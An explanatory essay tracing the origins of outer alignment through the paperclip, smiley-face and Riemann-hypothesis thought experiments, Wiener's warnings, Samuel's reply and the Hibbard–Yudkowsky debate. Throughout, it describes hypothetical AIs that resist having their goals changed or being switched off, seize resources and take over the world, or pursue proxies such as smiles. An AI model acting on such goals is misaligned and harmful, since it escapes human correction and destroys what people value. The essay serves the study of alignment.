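# The Smiley-Face and Paperclip Thought Experiments and the Origins of Outer Alignment

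## What are the smiley-face and paperclip examples, and what is outer alignment?

Outer alignment is the problem of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system an objective that captures what its designers want. The term dates from 2019, but people had already discussed the problem for years through short thought experiments, two of which became standard. In one, an AI with the goal of producing smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In the other, an AI with the goal of producing paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

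### The two cases

Suppose engineers want a machine that makes people happy. Happiness is hard to measure directly, so they train a program on photographs until it can tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Then they build a much more capable machine whose only goal is to bring about whatever the program classes as a smile. While this machine is weak, all goes well, because it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Later it becomes far cleverer than the engineers and acquires its own molecular-scale manufacturing. It can now easily make tiny smiley-faces in enormous numbers, and because the program classes them as smiles, the machine makes them out of everything within reach.

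Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI researcher who devised the example, added a nastier version in *Magical Categories* (2008). In this version, the program has learned to identify smiles exactly as the engineers would. The powerful machine then wires a human face into a permanent smile and starts making copies. A better smile detector would prevent the galaxy of smiley-faces but not the copied human faces, because the mistake in the second case was to make smiles the goal.

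The paperclip example is simpler. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goals, and the AI's top goal becomes making paperclips. It converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories and resists attempts to change its goal. Newcomers today are likely to meet a fuller version, such as the wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place. In that version, the AI also makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more paperclips, and humanity dies as a side effect when the AI uses up resources that people need to live.

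Most people's first reaction is that a machine which did this would be an idiot. The reply on LessWrong is that this is true by human standards, since humans also want life, love and variety, and a world of paperclips has none of these, but that the machine is doing extremely well if the only measure is the number of paperclips. Paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and people don't have strong feelings about paperclips as they do about curing cancer or winning wars.

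### The vocabulary

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom excluded Deep Blue, the chess computer, because it could only play chess. He also excluded the scientific community. It achieves things that no single person could, but it is too loosely organised to count as one intellect, and nobody can have a conversation with it. The smiley-face and paperclip examples both depend on the breadth of the definition, because a machine that was brilliant only at recognising faces or running a factory could not take over a planet.

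An *objective* is whatever a system's builders design or train it to score highly on. An objective written as a formula is called a utility function or a reward function. In the paperclip example, the formula just counts paperclips.

When people want something that is hard to put into a formula, they often use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Suppose a call-centre manager wants customers' problems solved. She cannot easily measure that, so she pays a bonus for short calls, because past records show that skilled staff finish faster. Then some staff notice that hanging up on a difficult caller shortens a call more than any amount of skill does. The average call gets shorter, the staff collect their bonuses, and fewer customers get help. Short calls went together with solved problems only as long as nobody was trying hard to make calls short. Smiles are a proxy for happiness in the same way,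 but a superintelligence would try much harder than a call-centre worker and would have many more options.

*Outer alignment* is the match between the objective a system is given and what its designers want. The call centre has an outer alignment problem because the staff did what the bonus rewarded, and it rewarded the wrong thing. *Inner alignment* is the match between the goal a trained system ends up pursuing and the objective it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction. Inner alignment needs a little more explanation, because in the call centre example we could assume that the staff wanted the bonus.

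In machine learning the programmers do not write the finished system's behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well. Scoring well in training is all that this process checks. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its designers train it on

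O_base = 1 if it reached a door, and 0 otherwise.

In those mazes a different objective would give identical scores:

O_alt = 1 if it reached something red, and 0 otherwise.

The training scores don't distinguish between the two. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program may head for a blue door, or it may competently head for the red objects. If it heads for the red objects when the designers wanted it to reach doors, they chose the right objective, so outer alignment succeeded but inner alignment failed.

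For Hubinger and colleagues, inner alignment is a problem only for a system that is itself an "optimizer", meaning that it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score highly on its own objective. Many later writers apply "inner alignment" more loosely, to whatever goal a trained system appears to pursue. On either usage, solving inner alignment does not solve outer alignment, or vice versa. Even with a flawless objective, training can produce a system that pursues red things instead. And if the training objective is a count of smiles, a system that pursues it faithfully is dangerous.

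### Two claims that both examples need

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, a machine will not come to share human values merely by becoming more intelligent.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources. A machine that maximizes smiles and a machine that maximizes paperclips would both do better if they had more energy and matter and if nobody could switch them off.

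Both examples depend on orthogonality, because otherwise a superintelligence would drop the silly goal before acting on it. They also depend on instrumental convergence, without which a machine with such a goal would be useless rather than dangerous.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) explain in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence will find the thesis false almost by definition. But the paperclip case would still matter, because a machine with great skill at planning and no moral insight would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

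### What an imagined case can establish

A thought experiment can refute a claim that something never happens by showing that it is possible. If someone claims that any machine clever enough to run the world would be too sensible to fill it with paperclips, a coherent description of a clever machine that isn't sensible is a counterexample. The weakness of this argument is that a description can be coherent, in the sense of being free of contradiction, and still describe something that nobody could build.

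Bostrom argued that the paperclip machine would refuse to change its goal because an agent judges its options by their consequences for the goals it has now. Rewriting its top goal would usually make that goal less likely to be achieved, so a rational agent will generally decline to do it. This argument applies only to a system with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom doubted that humans have one. Burden and colleagues similarly question the assumption that a superintelligence would maximise some quantity, since humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously choose their behaviour that way. The paperclip case therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would behave like this if it had a single fixed goal, but not the claim that anyone will build one.

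Hubinger and colleagues offer human evolution as an example. Because it actually happened, it is better evidence of what is possible than an imagined case like the paperclip maximizer. Natural selection favours organisms roughly according to how well they pass on their genes, and it produced brains that pursue goals. Yet humans place little explicit value on how common their genes become, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny.

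The smiley-face case is more useful for exposing the assumption that enough labelled examples will teach a machine what people mean by a word. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a training set in which people have labelled three pictures of smiles as positive and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. One rule that fits these labels counts human smiles but not molecular smiley-faces, and another fits equally well and counts both. The training set contains no molecular smiley-faces, so the labels give no reason to prefer either rule. The machine will adopt one according to how it generalises from examples, even though the correct rule depends on what people want and the pictures don't contain that information.

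This point applies to any system that learns a category from examples and is then given something new, even without the galaxy, the nanotechnology or the superintelligence. The system may still pick the good rule, but the examples alone do not guarantee it. A machine that generalises differently, or has more information about people than a stack of photographs provides, might well get it right.

Neither example shows how likely such an outcome is. For the paperclip scenario to happen, somebody has to give a powerful system an unlimited goal, the goal has to survive development unchanged, the system has to become far more capable than everyone else, and everyone has to fail to stop it in time. If each step had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent. These chances are arbitrary,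 and the story gives no basis for choosing between them. Bostrom described his whole paper as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and Burden and colleagues, retelling the paperclip case, note that the apocalyptic outcome is not guaranteed.

The paperclip example was deliberately improbable. Some people take comfort in the fact that no company is likely to build a superintelligence and tell it to make paperclips, but people can infer very little from this about the chance that a powerful system will have a less ridiculous goal that also leaves out most of what people care about. Estimating that chance would require knowing how engineers will specify objectives, how training affects a system's goals, and whether people can correct the system once it is running.

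### The dates and the people

The material behind the examples dates from 2001 to 2008, but the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" date from 2019, so calling either case an outer alignment example is a later reading. Bostrom's 2003 paper is about a superintelligence's "top goal" and its "initial motivations". In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is good for humanity, and described the main difficulty as communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good" to a machine when no set of examples can mark them all. The outer alignment reading is natural, but according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since rejected it for the paperclip case and said that he meant an inner alignment failure. The case was therefore given the new name *squiggle maximizer*, for an AI whose training left it with an arbitrary goal that nobody chose.

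Much of the early discussion took place on two email lists. Extropians was a list for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. Yudkowsky first mentioned the paperclip idea there, according to LessWrong. The other list, SL4, was a forum for arguments about superintelligence and its consequences. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute originally aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers that advanced AI would pose. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, after Singularity University bought its annual conference and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at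 Oxford in 2005. He also co-edited the book that includes Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), where the smiley-face case was published.

Bill Hibbard, the third main figure, worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he argued that nobody could control very intelligent machines with a list of laws, and that designers should instead use human happiness to reinforce the machines' behaviour and human unhappiness to discourage it. The smiley-face example began as an objection to an early form of that proposal, from 2001. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were already arguing about the proposal on SL4 in May 2003, when Yudkowsky's counterexample was "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The phrase survives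 because Hibbard (2003) quoted it the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, to disagree with it. After the mannequins had become smiley-faces, Hibbard complained in his *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky cared more about dramatic effect than about truth.

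## Who warned about machines that take wishes literally before 2001?

The idea that a machine might follow an instruction exactly and ruin the person who gave it is decades older than the smiley-face example. Its best-known early statement is in Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science* that grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

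### Wiener's machines

Wiener was arguing against a common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so that they can always step in and change what it does. His main counterexample was a checkers program. In the simplest game-playing programs, the programmer gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, and the program picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones that ended in wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs played markedly better than their programmers.

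Wiener worried most about speed. A person may need a long time to understand what a fast machine is doing, and by then the machine may have finished. An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

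His example of a war machine is closer to what people now call outer alignment. A machine could not learn to fight a nuclear war from real ones, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. But somebody has to write the rules that decide who wins a war game, and the resulting score is a proxy for what the country wants, like the short calls in the call centre. If the rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may learn a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and destroys the country.

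### The folk tales

Wiener thought that old stories about magic had already described this kind of failure. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and he is about to drown when the master comes back. Wiener added that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to look for the counter-spell in his master's library. The boy's wish for water was reasonable, but like the owner of the bottle factory, he didn't specify when to stop.

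In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man gets a talisman that grants three wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father then wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses the last wish to send it away. The paw delivered the £200, but in a way the father would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

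Wiener's remaining tale is from the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman breaks the seal on a genie's prison and finds that the genie has vowed to kill him. Wiener presented all three tales as examples of magic that takes words literally, but this one does not really fit, because the genie means harm from the start, regardless of the fisherman's wording. Better instructions are a sensible precaution with an obedient machine that takes them literally, but they don't help if the machine is already hostile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later preferred the story of King Midas, which has no villain.

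Wiener therefore argued that before we start such a machine, we need to be certain that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire" rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. Later writers on AI safety have often repeated this demand. It applies when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere effectively once it has started. If people can watch a slow machine and correct it, they don't have to state its purpose well at first.

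Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion named after the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that comes to life as a servant. He restated the moral of the tales more briefly: magic gives people what they ask for, whatever they meant. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned that machines may help us only "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". He did not expect the future to be a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He talked about machines getting the upper hand, but he put much of the blame on people who would not take the trouble to work out what they wanted.

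### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what was put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel held that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

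Even if Samuel was right about all of this, the bottle factory still bankrupts its owner. It has no will and has not malfunctioned. It is following the owner's instruction to make as many bottles as possible. Much of the danger lies in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions". A machine that works out for itself how to reach a goal may settle on steps that nobody has looked at, and a programmer can write the rules for deriving those steps without knowing what they are. Samuel's own program had beaten him by finding moves he had not foreseen.

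Arthur Samuel's reply is stronger against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up directing their Roman masters, and he thought that improvements in machines were bringing closer the takeover that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century. A reader could easily conclude that the checkers program would one day develop ambitions. Wiener didn't explain how that would happen, so Arthur Samuel was entitled to object. But the objection doesn't apply to the bottle factory or the war machine, because neither example depends on a machine having ambitions.

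Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". He also accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

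Yet in the same comments Samuel endorsed Wiener's remark from the early 1950s that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Giving a machine the wrong purpose is one of those shortcomings, so the two men agreed more than Samuel's tone suggests about where the harm would come from. They disagreed about how much harm a mistake could do before somebody corrected it. Samuel could point to two decades in which computers had done a great deal of good. That is some evidence for his view, but most of those computers worked under people who could stop them in time, and Wiener's demand was about machines that nobody could stop in time.

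### Knowing what to ask for

Other writers doubted that people could state their purposes correctly even if they tried. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots carry out the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued in 1974 that we could never finish repairing such a directive by adding what it leaves out. To make a robot perfectly safe by programming our purposes into it, we would need to know exactly all our needs and desires, now and in every situation that might arise.

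In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected that people would soon stop writing programs line by line. They would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He warned that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that we may find out too late that it has misread our goals. Like Wiener, he cited the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw.

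But Minsky also questioned whether there is always a clear wish to misread. He thought people who say they know what they want but can't express it are usually deceiving themselves, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous". He suggested that someone with three wishes from a genie would be tempted to use the first to ask what to wish for. He saw the "ultimate risk" in programs that pursue goals and also improve their own abilities. Slight carelessness in designing such powerful machines could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

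### The Riemann hypothesis example

A more extreme example is also attributed to Minsky. Somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing all humans in the process.

The evidence that Minsky invented the Riemann hypothesis example is thin. The earliest dated text known to contain it is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design proposal that the Singularity Institute released on 15 June 2001. In the glossary, Yudkowsky recalled first hearing the example from Minsky in slightly different words. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky and refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, so it adds no independent support.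 In his 1984 afterword, Minsky illustrated the danger of misread wishes with folk tales and science fiction but did not use the Riemann hypothesis. He may well have told the story in conversation or in a talk, and an earlier printed version may yet turn up. The example was certainly circulating by 2001, because Yudkowsky introduced it as a variant of one of the failures people most often asked him about.

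### What Yudkowsky made of it in 2001

Yudkowsky called the example the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", and he thought designers could avoid it. He distinguished a *supergoal*, which an AI values for its own sake, from a *subgoal*, which it pursues only because it expects doing so to serve another goal. A well-designed AI would treat proving the hypothesis as a subgoal, pursued because somebody had asked for a proof and the AI wanted to fulfil people's requests. Destroying the solar system would kill the person who had asked, so an AI that did so would be making a mistake by its own standards. Yudkowsky compared this mistake to putting your shoes on before your socks.

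He saw two main ways the catastrophe could still happen. In one, the AI might fail to foresee what its plan would do to people. He proposed simple triggers for caution to prevent this, such as having the AI check how many grams of matter a plan would affect and think much harder about consequences when the number was large. He added that an AI clever enough to take the solar system apart would be clever enough to notice that this was unfriendly, and that a system prone to such mistakes would first make many harmless ones in the laboratory.

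Alternatively, the designers might make the proof itself the AI's supergoal. Yudkowsky said this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he also thought that people worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of the same thing, giving the machine a goal without their reason for wanting it. The humans who ask for a proof want somebody to be alive to read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI whose only goal is the proof has neither of these preferences, and making the order more absolute does not add them.

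His reassurances work for a machine whose supergoal is already right. Greater intelligence will help a machine that cares about people see that a plan would hurt them, but a machine that cares only about the proof can notice the same harm and have no reason to avoid it. The argument from harmless early mistakes has a similar limit, because the machine in the smiley-face case gives no warning while it is weak.

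Yudkowsky understood part of this at the time. He listed converting all available matter into computers as a "convergent subgoal", describing instrumental convergence before it had that name. He wrote that the gain from using the whole solar system might be tiny, but a machine whose goals took no account of what was already there would still pursue it. He did not consider this a fatal problem, because a convergent subgoal cannot override a supergoal that forbids it. Everything then depends on getting the supergoal right, and he proposed building an AI that fully understood the complicated judgements people use to recognise unfriendly behaviour. According to Burden and colleagues, he has since said that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

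Bostrom used almost the same case in "Existential Risks" (2002), a survey of ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. A superintelligence is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom attributed the failure to designers who mistakenly promote a subgoal to a supergoal.

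### From spoken wishes to learned goals

These cases are on a different scale from Wiener's. His factory owner loses his money, and his war machine can destroy a country only because people have put it in charge of weapons. Wiener also expected the human brain to remain better than the machine at some level of thinking for a long time. The machine in the Riemann example takes the resources for itself, and nobody is clever enough to prevent it. If people could prevent it, a badly worded request for a proof would just waste some computer time.

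The smiley-face example kept this assumption but changed where the goal comes from. In the folk tales somebody makes a wish, and Yudkowsky's later Outcome Pump, an imagined wish-granting device, works in much the same way. People also wrote down the goals of Wiener's learning machines. The checkers program adjusted its weights, but its programmer decided what counted as winning, and the war machine would have learned a strategy for rules that somebody else had drawn up. In the smiley-face case, the machine learns what to aim at from labelled pictures, so engineers with a faulty smile detector can't reread the goal and see what they should have added, as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" can with his wish.

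## How did the smiley-face example arise, and how did Hibbard answer it?

The smiley-face example took shape during an argument between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky on public email lists in 2003 and again in 2006. Both expected machines far more intelligent than people, and both thought that the safety of such a machine would depend mainly on what it valued. They disagreed about whether a machine could acquire the right values by learning to recognise human happiness.

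### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) was a three-page column in *Computer Graphics*. He normally wrote about visualization, but he thought readers would be interested in machine intelligence because the inventor Ray Kurzweil had just given a popular talk on it at the Siggraph conference. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years, while Hibbard expected them within about 100.

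Hibbard started from Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He thought that any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn how to behave instead of following laws, and their emotions determine which behaviour they repeat. He therefore wanted to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, and let them learn how to behave from that.

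Designers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that the complex machines would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and use those predictions as values.

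While the simple machine is learning, a trainer can correct it when it mistakes a grimace for a smile. Once its recogniser is hard-wired into the complex machine, those corrections stop. The complex machine is then rewarded whenever the recogniser outputs "happy", and it can use all its intelligence to produce more of those outputs, so any mistake left in the recogniser becomes part of the machine's goal.

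Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then cause the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each child and gives attention where it is needed. He also wanted machines to place no value on their own interests. These precautions concern whose happiness counts and how the machine adds it up, but Hibbard took for granted that the machine would recognise happiness correctly.

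### The mannequins

The exchange began on 9 May 2003, when Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for building friendly AI in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He expected companies to build machines that pursued profit, and governments to build machines that pursued power, unless public pressure and regulation prevented it. He thought the guidelines would not stop them because they used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Yudkowsky replied the next day, acknowledging that his theory was unfinished. But he thought few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and he was more afraid that somebody would get the definitions wrong and build a machine that did something its makers never expected.

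On 26 May, Hibbard defended human happiness as a definition that a machine could use. He wrote that current or near-future technology could recognise emotions in faces and voices, whereas a phrase like "universal altruism" would mean nothing to a machine until it had connected the words to experience.

Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people euphoric, would satisfy Hibbard's definition, as would his quintillions of mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it could physically replace people with mannequins, and it might appear to work for longer if it calculated that it would lose the fight.

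Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky had described a reflex that seeks immediate satisfaction and has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world, and would learn that human happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who at first loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and connects these simple values to a much richer understanding of her as it learns. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but that it had never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

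This attractive reply shows only that human beings develop in this way. Evolution has equipped a baby's brain to become attached to people, but a machine that gets its rewards from smiles has no such capacity unless somebody builds it in. In the same message, Hibbard also defined intelligence as using a model of the world to predict how behaviour will affect one's values in the long run. On that definition, the model serves the values and does not replace them. A machine that valued only the sound of a happy voice could learn everything about marriage and still choose a tape recording because it was easier to obtain. Hibbard rejects the recording because he loves his wife as well as the sound of her voice.

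Four days earlier he had written that "values and intelligence are independent," in reply to people who thought a machine devoted to human happiness could never become more intelligent than humans. But his claim is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky's example depends on.

Hibbard also objected, more convincingly, that the same argument would work against any grounded definition of values. A sufficiently clever machine can probably fake anything a machine can detect. Designers can't avoid this problem by leaving the definition vague, because a machine has to run on something definite. Yudkowsky had accepted this on 10 May, when he wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, sensory information and computations. He had no such theory in 2003, so he could criticize Hibbard's proposal but not offer a complete alternative.

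### Smiley-faces and tanks

By 2006 Yudkowsky was drafting his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, and he asked the email lists to look for mistakes. The draft quoted Hibbard's column, followed it with a story about a neural network built for the US Army, and replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces. In the passage that Hibbard reproduced in *Reply to AIRisk*, Yudkowsky asked whether such a network would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same category as a smiling human face, and whether a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into it would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, he recalled having mentioned that Hibbard's AI "ends up tiling the galaxy" with them, although the draft had only asked whether it would.

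A mannequin at least has the shape of a person, so a fairly good recogniser of people could plausibly mistake it for one. The cartoon face is more memorable, but it let Hibbard reply much more easily that no intelligent machine could be so foolish.

The Army story was supposed to show a real machine making this kind of mistake. In Yudkowsky's fullest version, researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, to spot camouflaged tanks. They use 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly sorts 100 more photographs that they had held back, so they hand it over to the Pentagon, which finds that it does no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

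The tank story probably never happened. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spent years looking for the original experiment, set out the evidence in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Different versions place the story in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network learns the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. People who give a source cite somebody else who had heard the story, and the sources go back only to around 1992, to the philosopher and well-known AI critic Hubert Dreyfus. The sun shines on the tanks in Dreyfus's version but on the empty forest in Yudkowsky's. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that Dreyfus told the story twice in almost the same words but called it a "legend" only once.

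Laveen Kanal and a colleague did real research on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither he nor their 1964 paper mentions a failure of this kind. They also removed overall brightness when preparing the images, which makes it doubtful that their system could have relied on the weather.

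The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. In an email reproduced under the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin said the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Gwern thinks that the speakers were probably Kanal's group, and that people who retold the story turned Fredkin's question into a finding.

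In June 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky both discussed the Army's network as if it had existed. By 2008 Yudkowsky was calling the story a parable that "might or might not be fact". His argument doesn't depend on the story being true. If all the photographs share the same flaw, testing the network on photographs held back from the same collection won't reveal it. But an invented case isn't evidence of how often this happens, and Gwern argues that the legend makes the problem look more serious than it is. One of the better examples in his essay comes from a comparison published in 2019, in which an older kind of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, while a neural network relied on the horse itself.

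### Could a brilliant machine make such a stupid mistake?

Hibbard sent his objections to the draft on 5 June 2006. He said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, so he didn't see why its failure counted against him. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that drawings would "certainly not" fool it. He also said he had replaced the 2001 proposal with a better one in 2004. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he took the second objection further, accusing Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a drawing from a face.

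Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labelled examples. Hibbard could always say that he would use a different algorithm, but he had not presented one that avoided the problem. Yudkowsky also thought that Hibbard was picturing an AI that reads through its instructions and rejects them if they look wrong. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. A machine that runs on a faulty definition of happiness has no better definition to check it against. People tend to call an outcome stupid when it is far from their own goals, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had made this mistake for some years.

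The call-centre staff who hung up on difficult callers knew they were not solving anyone's problem. Similarly, a machine could distinguish smiley-faces from people and still fill the galaxy with smiley-faces if its objective counted both.

The smiley-face example combines a brilliant machine with a crude recogniser, as Hibbard himself had suggested in 2001. He proposed that "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness and that designers then hard-wire the result into more complex ones. In 2006 he revised the proposal, replying that the recogniser would be better than a human. The revision was sensible and answers the literal smiley-face case, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the original.

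The book's editors wanted contributors to name the people they were arguing against. Yudkowsky didn't like to quote emails that somebody might have written in half an hour, so he had looked for Hibbard's idea in print. He offered a footnote saying that Hibbard had changed his view. Hibbard asked him to use the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused, because he saw no relevant difference between the two proposals and thought outsiders would find the later one harder to follow. He could fairly use a published idea as a warning even after its author had changed his view, but Hibbard was entitled to an argument that the new version failed too, which he received on 12 June.

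### Fifteen labels and eighteen new objects

In that message Yudkowsky distinguished between discriminating and classifying. A program can discriminate between two pictures by comparing them pixel by pixel and finding that they differ. Classifying them also requires deciding which ones count as positive, and the pictures don't contain that information. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who wanted a weather detector. They used the same photographs and labels as in the tank story, with a slightly different algorithm, and found to their dismay that their network had learned to detect tanks. Whether detecting tanks or detecting weather is the right rule depends on what the researchers wanted.

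He then gave a worked example, an earlier version of the one in *Magical Categories*. The training set has 15 items. People have marked three smiles as positive and the rest as negative, namely six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car. The machine becomes a superintelligence and meets 18 new objects, which it could label in either of these ways:

| New objects | Number | What the designers want | What the machine might do |
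|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 2 | positive | positive |
| Smileys | 3 | negative | positive |
| Dogs, cats and boats | 8 | negative | negative |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | 5 | negative | negative |

The two labellings differ only on the three smileys, and both fit all 15 training items. So do a great many others. If the machine has no preference among rules, the old labels put no restriction on the new ones. Each new object can be positive or negative regardless of the rest, which gives

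2^18 = 262,144

possible labellings. Even if the machine somehow gets everything right except the smileys, 2^3 = 8 labellings remain, and the designers want only one of them.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky did the same calculation for pictures. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide those images into smiles and non-smiles. No training set could come close to ruling out all the wrong divisions one by one.

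But by this count, machines couldn't learn to recognise dogs either. One of the first people to comment on *Magical Categories* objected that Yudkowsky's argument, followed through, implied that neural networks never work, when they often do. They work because every learner favours some rules over others, which is called its inductive bias. Yudkowsky knew this, and the huge numbers do mean that the rule a machine learns depends almost entirely on this bias, but they don't show that the bias will lead it to a bad rule.

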